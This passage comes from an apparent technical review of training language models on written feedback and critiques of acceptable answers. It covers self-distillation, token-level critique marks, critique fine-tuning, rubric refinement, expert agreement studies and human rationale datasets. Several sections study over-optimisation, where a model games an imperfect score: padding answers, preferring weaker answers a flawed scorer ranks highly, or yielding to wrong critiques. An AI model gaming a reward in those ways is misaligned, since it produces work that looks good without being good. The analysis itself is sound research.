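| Average score | | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.344 |

The comment has made the teacher ten times less likely to mention the law, and this drop has the largest effect on the training step. The probabilities must add up to one, so the other two reasons both become more likely, and the bad one gains more. Criticising an adequate reason can therefore make a worse one more likely.

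With a fixed teacher, the student in this example would reach 0.525 if training continued long enough. In SDPO the teacher changes along with the student, so this isn't guaranteed. A second proof concerns early choices, which SDPO can misjudge because it compares predictions token by token and ignores how one token affects which tokens come later. In a two-step example, SDPO ends at an average score of 1/3, while a calculation that includes this effect reaches 2/5. A similar problem arises when an answer opens with advice instead of a question, because most of the consequences of that choice come later.

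Agrawal and colleagues' alternative, DistIL, gives more weight to answers that the teacher would actually produce. It minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T}\left[\log \pi_S(y)\right]$$

at each point the student reaches, and passes later disagreements back to earlier tokens. For a small idealised step, the change in average score is now η times the teacher's lead over the student, which is positive whenever the teacher is better. In the example, the same step would raise the average by about 0.02. DistIL also beat SDPO and GRPO on science, programming and mathematics problems.

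The guarantee is weaker than it looks for a saturated prompt, because the student already has the top score and no teacher can do better by the stated criterion. The theory allows for an unknown score that captures some further quality, but there still has to be a reason to believe that the comment raises that score.

### Marking phrases in the answer

A comment often concerns only a few words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, had GPT-4o write a critique of each answer and list the phrases that the critique praised or faulted. Every token in a praised phrase gets +1, every token in a faulted phrase gets −1, and the rest get 0. A smaller model learns to produce both the critique and the list, and PPO uses its marks to train the policy. In its simplest form the update is

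$$g = \sum_t \delta_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where δ is the mark on token t.

Praise has a direct effect here. The comment "Suggesting a talk with the manager was useful" would give that suggestion a score of +1, even if the answer had already passed and every other answer was just as good. The effect fades for a phrase that always receives praise, because PPO subtracts the expected score, which rises as the praise is repeated.

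Omissions are harder to mark. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the critique is that a summary leaves out the writer's worry that a publisher might reject the manuscript. The summary has no tokens about that worry, so GPT-4o marked "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor instead. A comment such as "It never asked whether the contract was signed in December" would cause the same problem. Some phrase in the answer would have to be marked as poor, and nothing would make the model more likely to ask the missing question.

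Text2Grad beat PPO, which used a single score per answer, on summaries, programming and question answering. But the smaller model was much better at finding faults in code than in general answers. In code, it found 71% of the tokens GPT-4o had faulted, and 84% of its negative marks agreed with GPT-4o's. On UltraFeedback, a collection of general questions, these figures were 22% and 46%. When GPT-4o reasoned first and marked about 30% of tokens, 93–96% of the marks were accurate, while marking 70% brought in stylistic and irrelevant words.

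### Learning to write the critique

Critique Fine-Tuning makes the comment itself the training target. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, gave a model a question x and someone else's answer y, and trained it to write GPT-4o's critique c:

$$\max_\theta \log P_\theta(c \mid x, y)$$

At test time the model answers questions without writing critiques. The training set had 50,000 questions, mostly mathematical, and GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct. Critique training was compared with supervised fine-tuning on the original answers, on the answers GPT-4o had approved, and on GPT-4o's own answers. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, it beat the best of these by 3.5 points on DeepSeek-Math-7B, 10.4 on Qwen2.5-7B and 6.7 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shorter critiques kept most of the gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the extra text wasn't the main cause.

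With this method, the model learns from a critique of a correct answer in the same way as from a critique of a wrong one, unless it could already predict the text. Because 56% of the answers were judged correct, comments on acceptable answers may have helped, but none of the main ablations trains on the two kinds of critique separately. They vary the dataset, the source of the answers, the critic, the length and the mix with ordinary examples. Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit to learning to criticise incorrect solutions, but their results don't establish this either. The critiques of wrong answers may have produced all of the benefit, or explaining why an answer is right may help just as much.

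The critiques were also imperfect. Of 50 that Wang and colleagues checked by hand, about 20% contained mistakes, including complaints about correct steps.

When another group tested the method, the gain shrank on one model and reversed on another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, trained on about 4,000 problems and averaged scores across eight reasoning benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-7B, Critique Fine-Tuning scored 34.76% and imitation scored 33.04%. On Qwen3-8B, Critique Fine-Tuning scored 54.23% and imitation scored 56.25%. The smaller dataset and better examples to imitate may explain these results. Critique training isn't reliably better than imitation, and learning to write comments like "Great answer" is unlikely to improve a model's advice.

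### Comments only where every answer fails

Zhang and colleagues' method, Critique-GRPO, combines comments with scores. The model writes a group of answers to a problem. If none is correct, the model uses critiques to revise them, and the method adds some of the revisions to the group, giving priority to correct ones. Training then compares each answer's score with the average of the enlarged group. Suppose eight wrong answers score 0 and one correct revision scores 1. The average is 0.11, so the revision gets an advantage of +0.89 and each wrong answer gets −0.11. Plain GRPO would have had no signal from the eight wrong answers alone. Critique-GRPO also strengthens the update for tokens in the revision that the model would rarely have written by itself.

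A single correct answer in the group is enough to prevent any revision, so the critiques have no effect on a saturated prompt.

Critique-GRPO averaged 47.08% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 42.66% for the best method that used scores alone, and 68.26% on Qwen3-8B, compared with 64.46%. Detailed critiques helped more than a bare verdict. On problems that the trained Qwen2.5-7B had failed four times out of four, step-by-step critiques led to a correct revision for 55% of the problems they covered, compared with 7% when the model was told only that its solution was wrong. However, adding a random revision to training gained only 0.6 points. Choosing better revisions added 0.7, and the extra weighting on unfamiliar tokens added 3.1. The critique was useful mainly because it produced correct solutions the model wouldn't otherwise have found, and an acceptable answer to the sales question has no such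 obvious failure to correct.

### When the comment is wrong

All the routes that use revisions depend on the model following the comment, but a model may also follow a bad comment. In *CompassJudger-2*, a 2025 study of judge models, several models revised their answers using critiques from two different judges. The better judge's critiques improved every model's score, while the weaker judge's often lowered it. That test changed no weights, but self-distillation on a worsened answer would train the student to give it as its normal response.

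Tayal and colleagues warn that training a model with critiques in its prompt may teach it to follow them even when they are wrong. A score that falls when a revision gets worse partly protects against this. If the user's next message says that everyone moves sales between months, a model that gives in and recommends the false entry loses marks. But if a reviewer wrongly objects to a sound reason, and the rubric only requires some reason, the model can give in without losing marks.

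*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a filter for bad critiques. The model revises its answer using the critique, and the filter keeps the critique for training only if the revision is correct and a second check finds the critique relevant and useful. If the first answer is wrong, the correctness check is informative because the critique has to help fix the answer. If the first answer is already acceptable, any comment that leaves its verdict intact will pass the correctness check, including "Open more warmly" and a mistaken objection to the reason given for the verdict. Only the usefulness check can then filter out bad critiques, and it requires a person or a model to judge whether the revised answer is better.

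## Can two good answers be told apart reliably?

To check whether a revision improves on an acceptable answer, someone has to compare two good answers. These comparisons become more common as models improve. If 50% of a model's answers pass, both answers in a random pair pass 25% of the time. If 95% pass, both pass 90% of the time. Mistakes in these comparisons do more damage than mistakes about bad answers, because training pushes a model towards whatever scores highest.

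### Why mistakes at the top cost the most

Over-optimisation means training so hard against an imperfect score that the score rises while real quality falls. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out which scoring mistakes cause it. They started from the usual training objective, in which β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The policy that does best on this objective has an exact formula:

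$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π₀ is the reference model and r is the score. Training multiplies each answer's probability under π₀ by an exponential of its score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, an answer with the top score gets 2.7 times the boost of one that scores 0.9, and 148 times the boost of one that scores 0.5.

Now suppose that an answer's true quality is its rank among everything the reference model might write, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The scorer uses the same range but puts some answers in the wrong order. If q(u) is the true quality of the answer that gets score u, the theorem gives the trained model's average quality as

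$$Q = \frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

Q is also the chance that the trained model's answer beats a random one from the reference model, so 0.5 means no improvement. By the same theorem, a bad ranking moves the model exactly as far from the reference model in KL distance as a good one does, so the KL penalty can't be used to detect a bad ranking.

Zhang and colleagues used the formula for two thought experiments. In the first, the scorer reverses the order of only the best answers, or of only the worst. These are the values of Q when it reverses half of them:

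| β (lower means harder training) | Correct order | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Errors in how the scorer ranks the worst half of answers hardly matter, because a well-trained model rarely writes those answers. If the scorer reverses the ranking of the best half, quality rises at first because the scorer still ranks good answers above bad ones. Quality then falls back towards 0.5 through over-optimisation, as the model learns to prefer the weakest of the good answers.

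In the second experiment, the scorer instead ranks only the top answers correctly. If it gets the top 40% right and reverses the rest, Q at β = 0.1 is 0.89, almost as good as a perfect scorer's 0.90. If it gets only the top 10% right, Q is 0.64 at β = 0.1 but 0.97 at β = 0.02.

These results assume that training reaches the best possible policy, which real training only approaches. A bigger problem for feedback on acceptable answers is that the theorem measures quality by rank, and ranks are evenly spaced by definition. If the top half of a model's answers are all equally good, reversing their order does no harm, but the formula still gives a large loss. The theorem shows where ranking errors would do harm, provided the answers differ in quality.

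### Writing the difference into the rubric

Zhang and colleagues then tried to build a scorer that works at the top. Their starting point was a rubric that GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompt alone, with yes-or-no criteria weighted from 1 to 3. Good answers often tie on such a rubric. To break the ties, they collected answers from strong models and repeated two steps:

1. Score all the collected answers with the current rubric and take the top two.
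2. Ask GPT-4.1 what distinguishes them, and have it add the difference to the rubric as a new or sharper criterion.

In one example, two answers to a prompt about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. Comparing them produced the criterion that the answer must mention urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one did.

To test the refined rubrics, they trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and used GPT-4.1-mini to check its answers against the criteria. The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the "diverse" condition, they sampled 16 answers per prompt from a wider set of strong models. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, a version of the same model that reasons before it answers.

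| Training | General win rate | Health win rate | HealthBench score | Finance win rate | PRBench finance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 10.8% | 0.172 | 5.8% | 0.174 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 35.9% | 25.8% | 0.300 | 26.0% | 0.222 |
| First rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| After one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
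| After one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
| After four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 0.296 |
| After four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

In health, refining the rubric by comparing one pair of good answers added 0.7 points to the win rate, which is well within the noise for 1,000 test prompts. Using four pairs of great and diverse answers added 12.7 points. When training continued for extra steps, models trained on the first rubric, or on one refined with a single pair, peaked early and then got rapidly worse. Models trained on rubrics refined with diverse pairs declined only late in training.

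GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup so that a mismatch between two judges' preferences couldn't affect the comparison, but it means that the win rates measure how well a rubric captures GPT-4.1's preferences. The two outside benchmarks, which use criteria from experts, are better evidence of whether those preferences are right. The benchmark scores broadly agree with the win rates. HealthBench rose from 0.300 to 0.351 and the finance benchmark from 0.269 to 0.302. After one good pair, though, HealthBench fell slightly while the health win rate rose.

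Scoring an answer against expert criteria is still not the same as having an expert read it. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained another model on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench's heart questions. An independent clinician found 61% of its answers acceptable, a higher share than the automated scoring passed.

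### What the comparison finds

Even the refined rubrics were poor at ranking good answers. Zhang and colleagues took pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B, the stronger model, and checked how often each rubric ranked them the same way as GPT-4.1. The first rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on 40.3% of pairs, and the best refined one on 49.2%. On pairs from the weaker base model, agreement ranged from 66% to 70%.

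These figures count ties as wrong, so 49% isn't the same as guessing. A tie also does less harm than a wrong choice, because the model learns nothing from that pair. Still, the best rubric failed to pick GPT-4.1's preferred answer in half of the pairs where, according to the theorem, accuracy matters most. The rubric from diverse pairs was slightly less accurate than the one from four ordinary great pairs (47.9%), yet it trained the better model, so this measure of accuracy misses some of what makes a rubric useful.

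The new criteria weren't always deep either. A language model sorted the changes made to the health rubrics, and the largest group, at 16.7%, required explicit statements or justifications. Great and good pairs produced these about equally often. Great pairs led to somewhat more criteria about risk and scope, while good pairs led to more corrections of plain errors. Requiring an explicit statement can be important, as with the urgent imaging, but a model can meet that requirement by adding a sentence.

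Suppose the two top answers about the January sale both advise against the December entry and suggest talking to the manager. One explains that people who rely on the accounts would be misled. The other says the entry may be illegal and includes a draft email. GPT-4.1 could write a criterion about misled readers or one about draft emails, and either would break the tie. Any two texts differ somewhere, so a model that has to name a difference will always find one. Under this procedure, GPT-4.1 also decides whether that difference is worth rewarding.

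### Experts and models on the same pairs

A direct test of such decisions needs a judge other than the model under test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes such a test for AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. Four researchers worked on each question, first alone and then in two pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores.

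Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of a researcher in the other pair 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% across all the revised judgements. Agreement reached 68% only among revised judgements in which the researcher was strongly confident, and these made up 65 of 353 comparisons. Requiring a gap of at least two points between the scores raised agreement to 83%, but left fewer than 20 comparisons. Baig and colleagues compared researchers who hadn't talked to each other, so one person giving in to another can't alone explain the increase.

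The final benchmark keeps only clear cases, in which a strongly confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other. It has 92 pairs, many of which compare proposals written for different questions. Other researchers agree with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance.

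Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill. On 92 pairs, guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 19 times in 20, and the true range is wider because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. The lowest-scoring model agreed with the researchers about 41% of the time, but with so few pairs that may be bad luck.

Readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the comparison was unfair because the researchers could discuss their judgements and the models couldn't. The reply conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. One reader also estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. So 77% is not the limit of what experts could do, and models might also improve if they could discuss their judgements. Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort setting to 60% at its highest.

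Some of the models' errors came from focusing on how well a proposal answered its question, which the instructions told judges not to do. The models did this especially when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same set-up, it got only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question right. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. This bias should matter less for ordinary answers, where responding to the prompt is part of the job. But it means a judge can be consistently wrong, which is worse for training than random error.

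The probabilities models gave also shifted by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. In one experiment, Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' preferences and asked for about 100 words of justification with each judgement. Many of the justifications used shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. A model can write a fluent justification even when its judgement is close to a guess.

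Models do much better when they can test their ideas. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems on which they designed experiments, read the results and tried again. A separate coding agent ran the experiments so that programming skill wouldn't affect the scores. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing of the best human expert on each task to reach the same score (a factor of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't conflict with the results of *TASTE*, which tested different models on a different skill. Those models chose between two written proposals and had no experimental results to correct a bad preference.

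### When a stated difference is information

Agreement between reviewers gives a rough idea of how much a single judgement is worth. Suppose one of two answers really is better, and each reviewer independently picks it with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 53% then means that each reviewer is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 68% means 80%. In every hundred choices, the right ones outnumber the wrong ones by 24 in the first case and by 60 in the second. A developer who trains on thousands of these choices can therefore get a useful signal even from weak judgements, which may be part of why imperfect rubrics still improved Qwen3-8B-Base.

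This works only if reviewers' mistakes are independent. If every reviewer slightly prefers longer answers, they'll agree more often without being more accurate, and more data will teach the model to pad its answers.

Telling two good answers apart also requires that one be better. Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to trace 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to someone not knowing relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise. More careful reading can settle the misreadings, and an experiment can often settle the expectations. But 21% came from researchers weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, and in those cases both may have fully understood the proposals.

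The comments on the January sale differ in the same way. A second reviewer can check "It never asked whether the contract was signed in December" by working out whether the right advice depends on the date. If it does, there is a real difference between an answer that asks and one that doesn't. The comment that misleading people is a stronger reason than illegality is harder to settle, but it can still be tested. An answer that gives the better reason should hold up when the user says the company's lawyer has approved the entry.

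A comment such as "Open more warmly" doesn't affect the advice in an answer. It could still show what users like, if reviewers who haven't read the comment also tend to choose the warmer answer. If those reviewers split evenly, or if a judge's choice changes when the two answers swap places, the comment gives a reason for a preference that isn't reliable. Training on it would then teach the model one reviewer's taste, or a choice that depended on which answer came first.

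## What do annotators' written reasons add to their choices?

When someone picks one of two acceptable answers, the choice doesn't show which difference between the answers led to it. Several datasets therefore include rationales, which are people's written reasons for a rating or choice.

### One pair, with and without a reason

Suppose two answers both advise the user against recording the January sale in December. Answer A asks whether the customer signed the contract in December. Answer B doesn't ask this and is 60 words shorter. A reviewer prefers A.

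A very simple reward model might score answers on just two features, asking about the date and being long, and start with no weight on either. The standard update for a preference pair is

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(1-p)\,d$$

In this formula, w is the list of weights, d records how A differs from B on each feature, η is the step size, and p is the probability the reward model gives the reviewer's choice before the update. At the start, p is 0.5. If A counts as one unit higher than B on both features, both weights rise by 0.5η, so length gets as much credit as the question. The reward model would then give the same score to a short answer that asks the question and a long one that doesn't. If the reviewer had written "It asks when the customer signed", a developer could raise the weight on that feature alone, and the short answer would score higher.

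More choices could also separate the effect of length from the effect of asking questions, as long as some long answers contain no questions and some short ones do. In that case, the reason only reduces the number of choices needed. But a reason can also describe something that neither answer contains, such as who the entry would mislead, which a choice between A and B can't convey.

### What people see and what they write

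In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 7,000 annotators commented on models' answers or edited them in response to other people's comments. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected choices between answers from the same source, with short reasons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For OpenAI's Collective Alignment 1, about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked answers and rated criteria for a good answer. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned those criteria into rubrics.

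| Dataset | What people saw | What they gave | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Two answers from different models | 2–10 sentences on each, opening with a grade from "not" to "perfectly" helpful | 3–5 people per task, keeping the three who agreed most |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Two answers from different models | A choice on a six-step scale and a reason of 1–2 sentences | The same, and no pairs with large disagreements |
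| Community Alignment | Four answers, at each of 2–4 turns | A choice, with a reason for 44% of comparisons | Training tasks, attention tests, audits of the reasons |
| Collective Alignment 1 | Four answers | A ranking, ratings of six given criteria from −10 to +10, and optional criteria of their own | Language-model filters for unusable criteria |

The instructions annotators receive affect what their reasons can show. The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines put helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and mostly leave length and complexity for breaking ties. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues told people to rely only on their own opinions and values. A HelpSteer3-Preference reason therefore partly shows how someone applied NVIDIA's guidelines, while a Community Alignment reason is closer to what the person cares about. About half of the HelpSteer3-Preference reasons contain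 a word about correctness, about half contain a word about clarity, and 31% contain a word about length or detail. One person in Community Alignment chose an answer for "its measured advice and recognizing each child develops at their own pace".

Community Alignment also had the most direct checks on the reasons. Each annotator first completed ten training tasks, including attention tests in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt. Auditors graded the reasons from more than 1,000 conversations, and a group of annotators could start the main task only when at least 85% of its reasons were of medium or high quality. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 people for failing checks, and looked for reasons that people had copied or written with AI. They required every reason to be in English so that auditors could read it, although 66% of the comparisons were in other languages. Some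 people may have simplified their reasons as a result.

### Turning comments into edits

The HelpSteer3 editors worked mainly on answers that were acceptable but could be better. Wang and colleagues left out answers that most annotators had graded perfectly helpful, because an edit couldn't meaningfully improve them, and answers graded not helpful, because they needed a complete rewrite.

In one example, the whole prompt was "Tourism marriage", and the answer explained destination weddings in eight points with a list of popular places. One annotator called it mostly helpful and suggested no change. Another gave the same grade but found the point about "unique experiences" generic and unnecessary. A third called it perfectly helpful. The edit that Wang and colleagues accepted deleted only that one point about "unique experiences". They rejected another edit that also deleted a point about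 the local economy and added advice on vendors and legal ceremonies, which none of the comments had requested.

Wang and colleagues used this data to train two 70-billion-parameter models, one to write comments and one to edit answers. The table shows the results of applying these models to answers from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B. The scores are win rates against answers from older GPT-4 models, as judged by a GPT-4 model.

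| Answers | AlpacaEval (easier prompts) | Arena Hard (harder prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Edited without comments | 67.4 | 84.5 |
| Edited with comments | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Edited with comments, after reinforcement learning for the editor | 62.8 | 87.0 |

Comments raised scores by 1.9 points on harder prompts and lowered them by three on easier ones. The Arena Hard scores have margins of error of about 1.5 points, so this is weak evidence that comments help. The editor that worked without comments had also learned from human edits made in response to comments, so the comparison measures only the value of seeing a comment while editing.

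The first version of the editor returned about 30% of answers unchanged even when the comments described a clear flaw, a problem that reinforcement learning fixed. Wang and colleagues think this happened because human edits keep most of the original words, so copying was an easy way to reduce the training error.

Many of the generated comments praised or described the answer without suggesting a change. To find useful ones, Wang and colleagues generated up to 64 per answer and prioritized those containing words such as "however", "lack" or "improve". Going from about two usable comments to sixteen raised the Arena Hard score from 87.0 to 89.0. Adding several drafts per prompt and a better model to select the final answer raised it to 92.7. In a small test of the full system, people preferred its answer on 16 prompts and the original on 7, and rated the two about the same on 21. If there were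 no real difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time.

Until this point, the model that wrote the original answers had not changed. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on the full system's answers, its Arena Hard score rose from 85.0 to 88.4 without any comments at test time. The full system also selected the best of several drafts, so the gain can't be attributed to the comments alone.

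### Turning reasons into rubrics

Hitzig and colleagues started with about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, after discarding entries such as "I like this". The full version of CoVal keeps all of these criteria, even when they conflict. It scores an answer as

$$S(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j\,\in\,C(y)} \bar{a}_j\, n_j^{1/4}$$

C(y) is the set of criteria that answer y meets, ā is a criterion's average rating, n is the number of people who rated it, and M is the highest achievable total. Before dividing by M, a criterion that sixteen people rate +8 on average contributes 16, while one that a single person wrote and rated +8 contributes 8. Participants never saw each other's written criteria, so a good idea from one person gets the lower weight even if everyone would have agreed with it. A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria per prompt and weights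 them equally.

In one example, a parent asks for help talking to their child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Two versions of GPT-5 both gave useful and respectful advice. The version that reasons before answering met all four core criteria, while the chat version missed two. One was to encourage the parent to express unconditional love, and the other was to include at least three conversation starters and a short script. A ranking would only have shown that people preferred the reasoning version's answer. With the criteria, a developer can decide whether to train the chat version to meet either criterion, both or neither.

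Hitzig and colleagues then tested whether the rubrics could predict choices between new answers. For 140 prompts, they had a language model rewrite the answer people had originally ranked highest in two ways, one guided by the rubric and the other aiming only for general helpfulness and clarity. Then 982 people, including 297 who hadn't taken part before, ranked the three versions. Individual people preferred the answer with the higher CoVal score in a little over 60% of comparisons, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. CoVal scores agreed with the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. This figure is probably higher because differences between individuals partly cancel out in a combined ranking.

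This test is relevant to acceptable answers because all three versions descended from an answer that people already liked. As in other comparisons near the top of the scale, the rubric predicted people's choices only slightly better than chance when two scores were close. The test compared the rubrics only with chance. A model's own rubric for the same prompts might have done as well, so the result doesn't establish how much the human reasons added.

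### Training on the reason itself

A model can also learn from the text of a reason. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added a second term to direct preference optimisation:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) + \gamma \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)\right]$$

The first term, the usual one, makes the preferred answer y_w more likely relative to the rejected answer y_l. The second, weighted by γ, trains the policy to write the reason r when prompted to explain why y_w is better. Once the policy clearly favours the preferred answer, the first term has little effect, but the second keeps training the policy until it can predict the reason. A pair of very similar answers can therefore still contribute to training. The effect on ordinary answers is indirect, though, because the policy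 is trained to explain preferences and must then apply those explanations when it writes.

Just and colleagues had language models write the reasons because human-written ones would have been expensive. On the Orca dataset, ordinary preference training of Mistral-7B-Instruct needed about 9,000 pairs to reach a 60% win rate against the original model, with GPT-4o as the judge. Training with reasons needed about 3,000 pairs to reach the same rate and eventually passed 66%.

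Much of this change may have been in style. Answers averaged 2,021 characters from the model trained without reasons and 364 from the one trained with them. Just and colleagues observed that answers became much shorter when the reasons mentioned conciseness. Accuracy on trivia questions rose by only 0.8 points on Orca and 1.6 on a second dataset. The model also learned faster from general reasons than from detailed ones, perhaps because clarity and directness come up in many pairs and are easy to apply to new answers.

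The content of the reasons mattered. When Just and colleagues reversed the meaning of the reasons, the resulting model won 10% of comparisons with the model trained on the originals and lost 87%. When they shuffled detailed reasons among unrelated pairs, the model won less than 1%. The mismatched text probably damaged the model in that last test, so the result is stronger evidence that wrong reasons do harm than that right ones help.

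The accompanying theory doesn't settle the question either. Just and colleagues proved that reasons can reduce the number of examples needed, and that the reduction is largest when the choice almost determines the reason, as with "it is clearer". The proven reduction is smaller for a reason that mentions the contract date, because it contains much more information than the choice does.

Song and colleagues (2026) later got good results from a similar term that trained the model to predict critiques of its answers, but those critiques, too, were written by a language model. The projects that collected human reasons didn't run this test. Wang and colleagues trained their HelpSteer3-Preference reward models on people's scores and choices, and even the models that wrote a critique before judging were rewarded for matching those scores and choices. Zhang and colleagues suggested adding their annotators'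 explanations to preference training but didn't try it.

### Reasons that come after the choice

In these datasets, people generally chose between answers before explaining why. Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference had to begin their reason by stating which response was better, and participants in Collective Alignment 1 ranked the answers before they rated any criteria. Someone who preferred an answer for its friendly tone might then write that it was thorough, because that seems a more respectable reason. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the six ready-made criteria could also have suggested reasons that people hadn't considered.

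One way to check a stated reason is to change the feature it mentions and see whether new people's choices change. CoVal's rubric-guided rewrites come close to this test, but each could include up to three criteria. Hitzig and colleagues also report how well the scores predicted rankings, but not how often the rubric-guided version beat the generic one.

People who make the same choice may also have different reasons, as the two "mostly helpful" comments on destination weddings show. For a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants on average favoured presenting both sides so the user could decide, but also favoured taking a clear, one-sided stance. An answer can't fully do both, and the written criteria at least make visible this conflict that averaging the ratings hides.

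### Disagreements and ties

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, argue that datasets should preserve legitimate disagreement. They give two examples in which annotators split over acceptable answers. When a prompt asked whether a language model would need a body to be sentient, some annotators preferred a firm "no" and others preferred an answer that left the question open. When a user wanted five blue cocktail recipes, annotators disagreed over whether the answer should start with a friendly introduction or go straight to the recipes. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis that found disagreement in more than 30% of examples in two preference datasets, with plain mistakes explaining fewer than a quarter of those cases. Annotators' written reasons can help to tell a mistake from a difference in values, but they don't always settle which it is.

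The HelpSteer3 filters do the opposite of what Xu and colleagues recommend. Agreement in HelpSteer3-Preference is very high (0.89, where 1 is perfect), but only after Wang and colleagues removed outlying judgements and the most contested pairs. They had checked some early outliers, such as one person finding fault with an answer that four others called perfect, and concluded that the outlier was usually mistaken. But when an answer is acceptable, that person may be the only one who noticed a real flaw.

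In a tie, unlike a disagreement, each person may consider the answers equally good. HelpSteer3-Preference had no option for ties, so annotators had to mark the shorter answer as "slightly better" and write a reason for it. If they had chosen at random, many ties would have averaged out to zero, and Wang and colleagues left such pairs out of reward-model training. But three annotators who follow the rule will agree, so the tie enters training as if they really preferred the shorter answer. This can't have dominated the data, since the reward model trained on the English part still favoured longer answers. A "no difference" option would avoid the problem and spare annotators from inventing a reason.

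### When the answers are too similar

Even honest and careful reasons can't make up for too narrow a set of answers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, people's choices can't show who would have preferred a religious one.

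They measured the problem with two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression. Across 21 models and a set of everyday prompts, four answers sampled from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30%. When the prompt asked for four answers at once "that represent diverse values", these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

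People's preferences varied much more than the models' answers. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, offering them a standard answer from Llama 3.3 70B and three answers written to represent different values. Their main analysis leaves out every case in which someone picked the standard answer, which happened 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. The standard answer was therefore more popular than that analysis suggests, although preferences still varied widely when the researchers included those cases.

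They then tested whether a model could learn each value from different sets of answers. They had GPT-4o pick the answer that best fitted the value, trained Llama 3.1 8B on those choices using direct preference optimisation, and had GPT-4o compare the trained model with the original. A win rate of 50% means the trained model did no better or worse than the original.

| Value to learn | Answers sampled from one model | Answers from 21 models | One model asked for diverse values |
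|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

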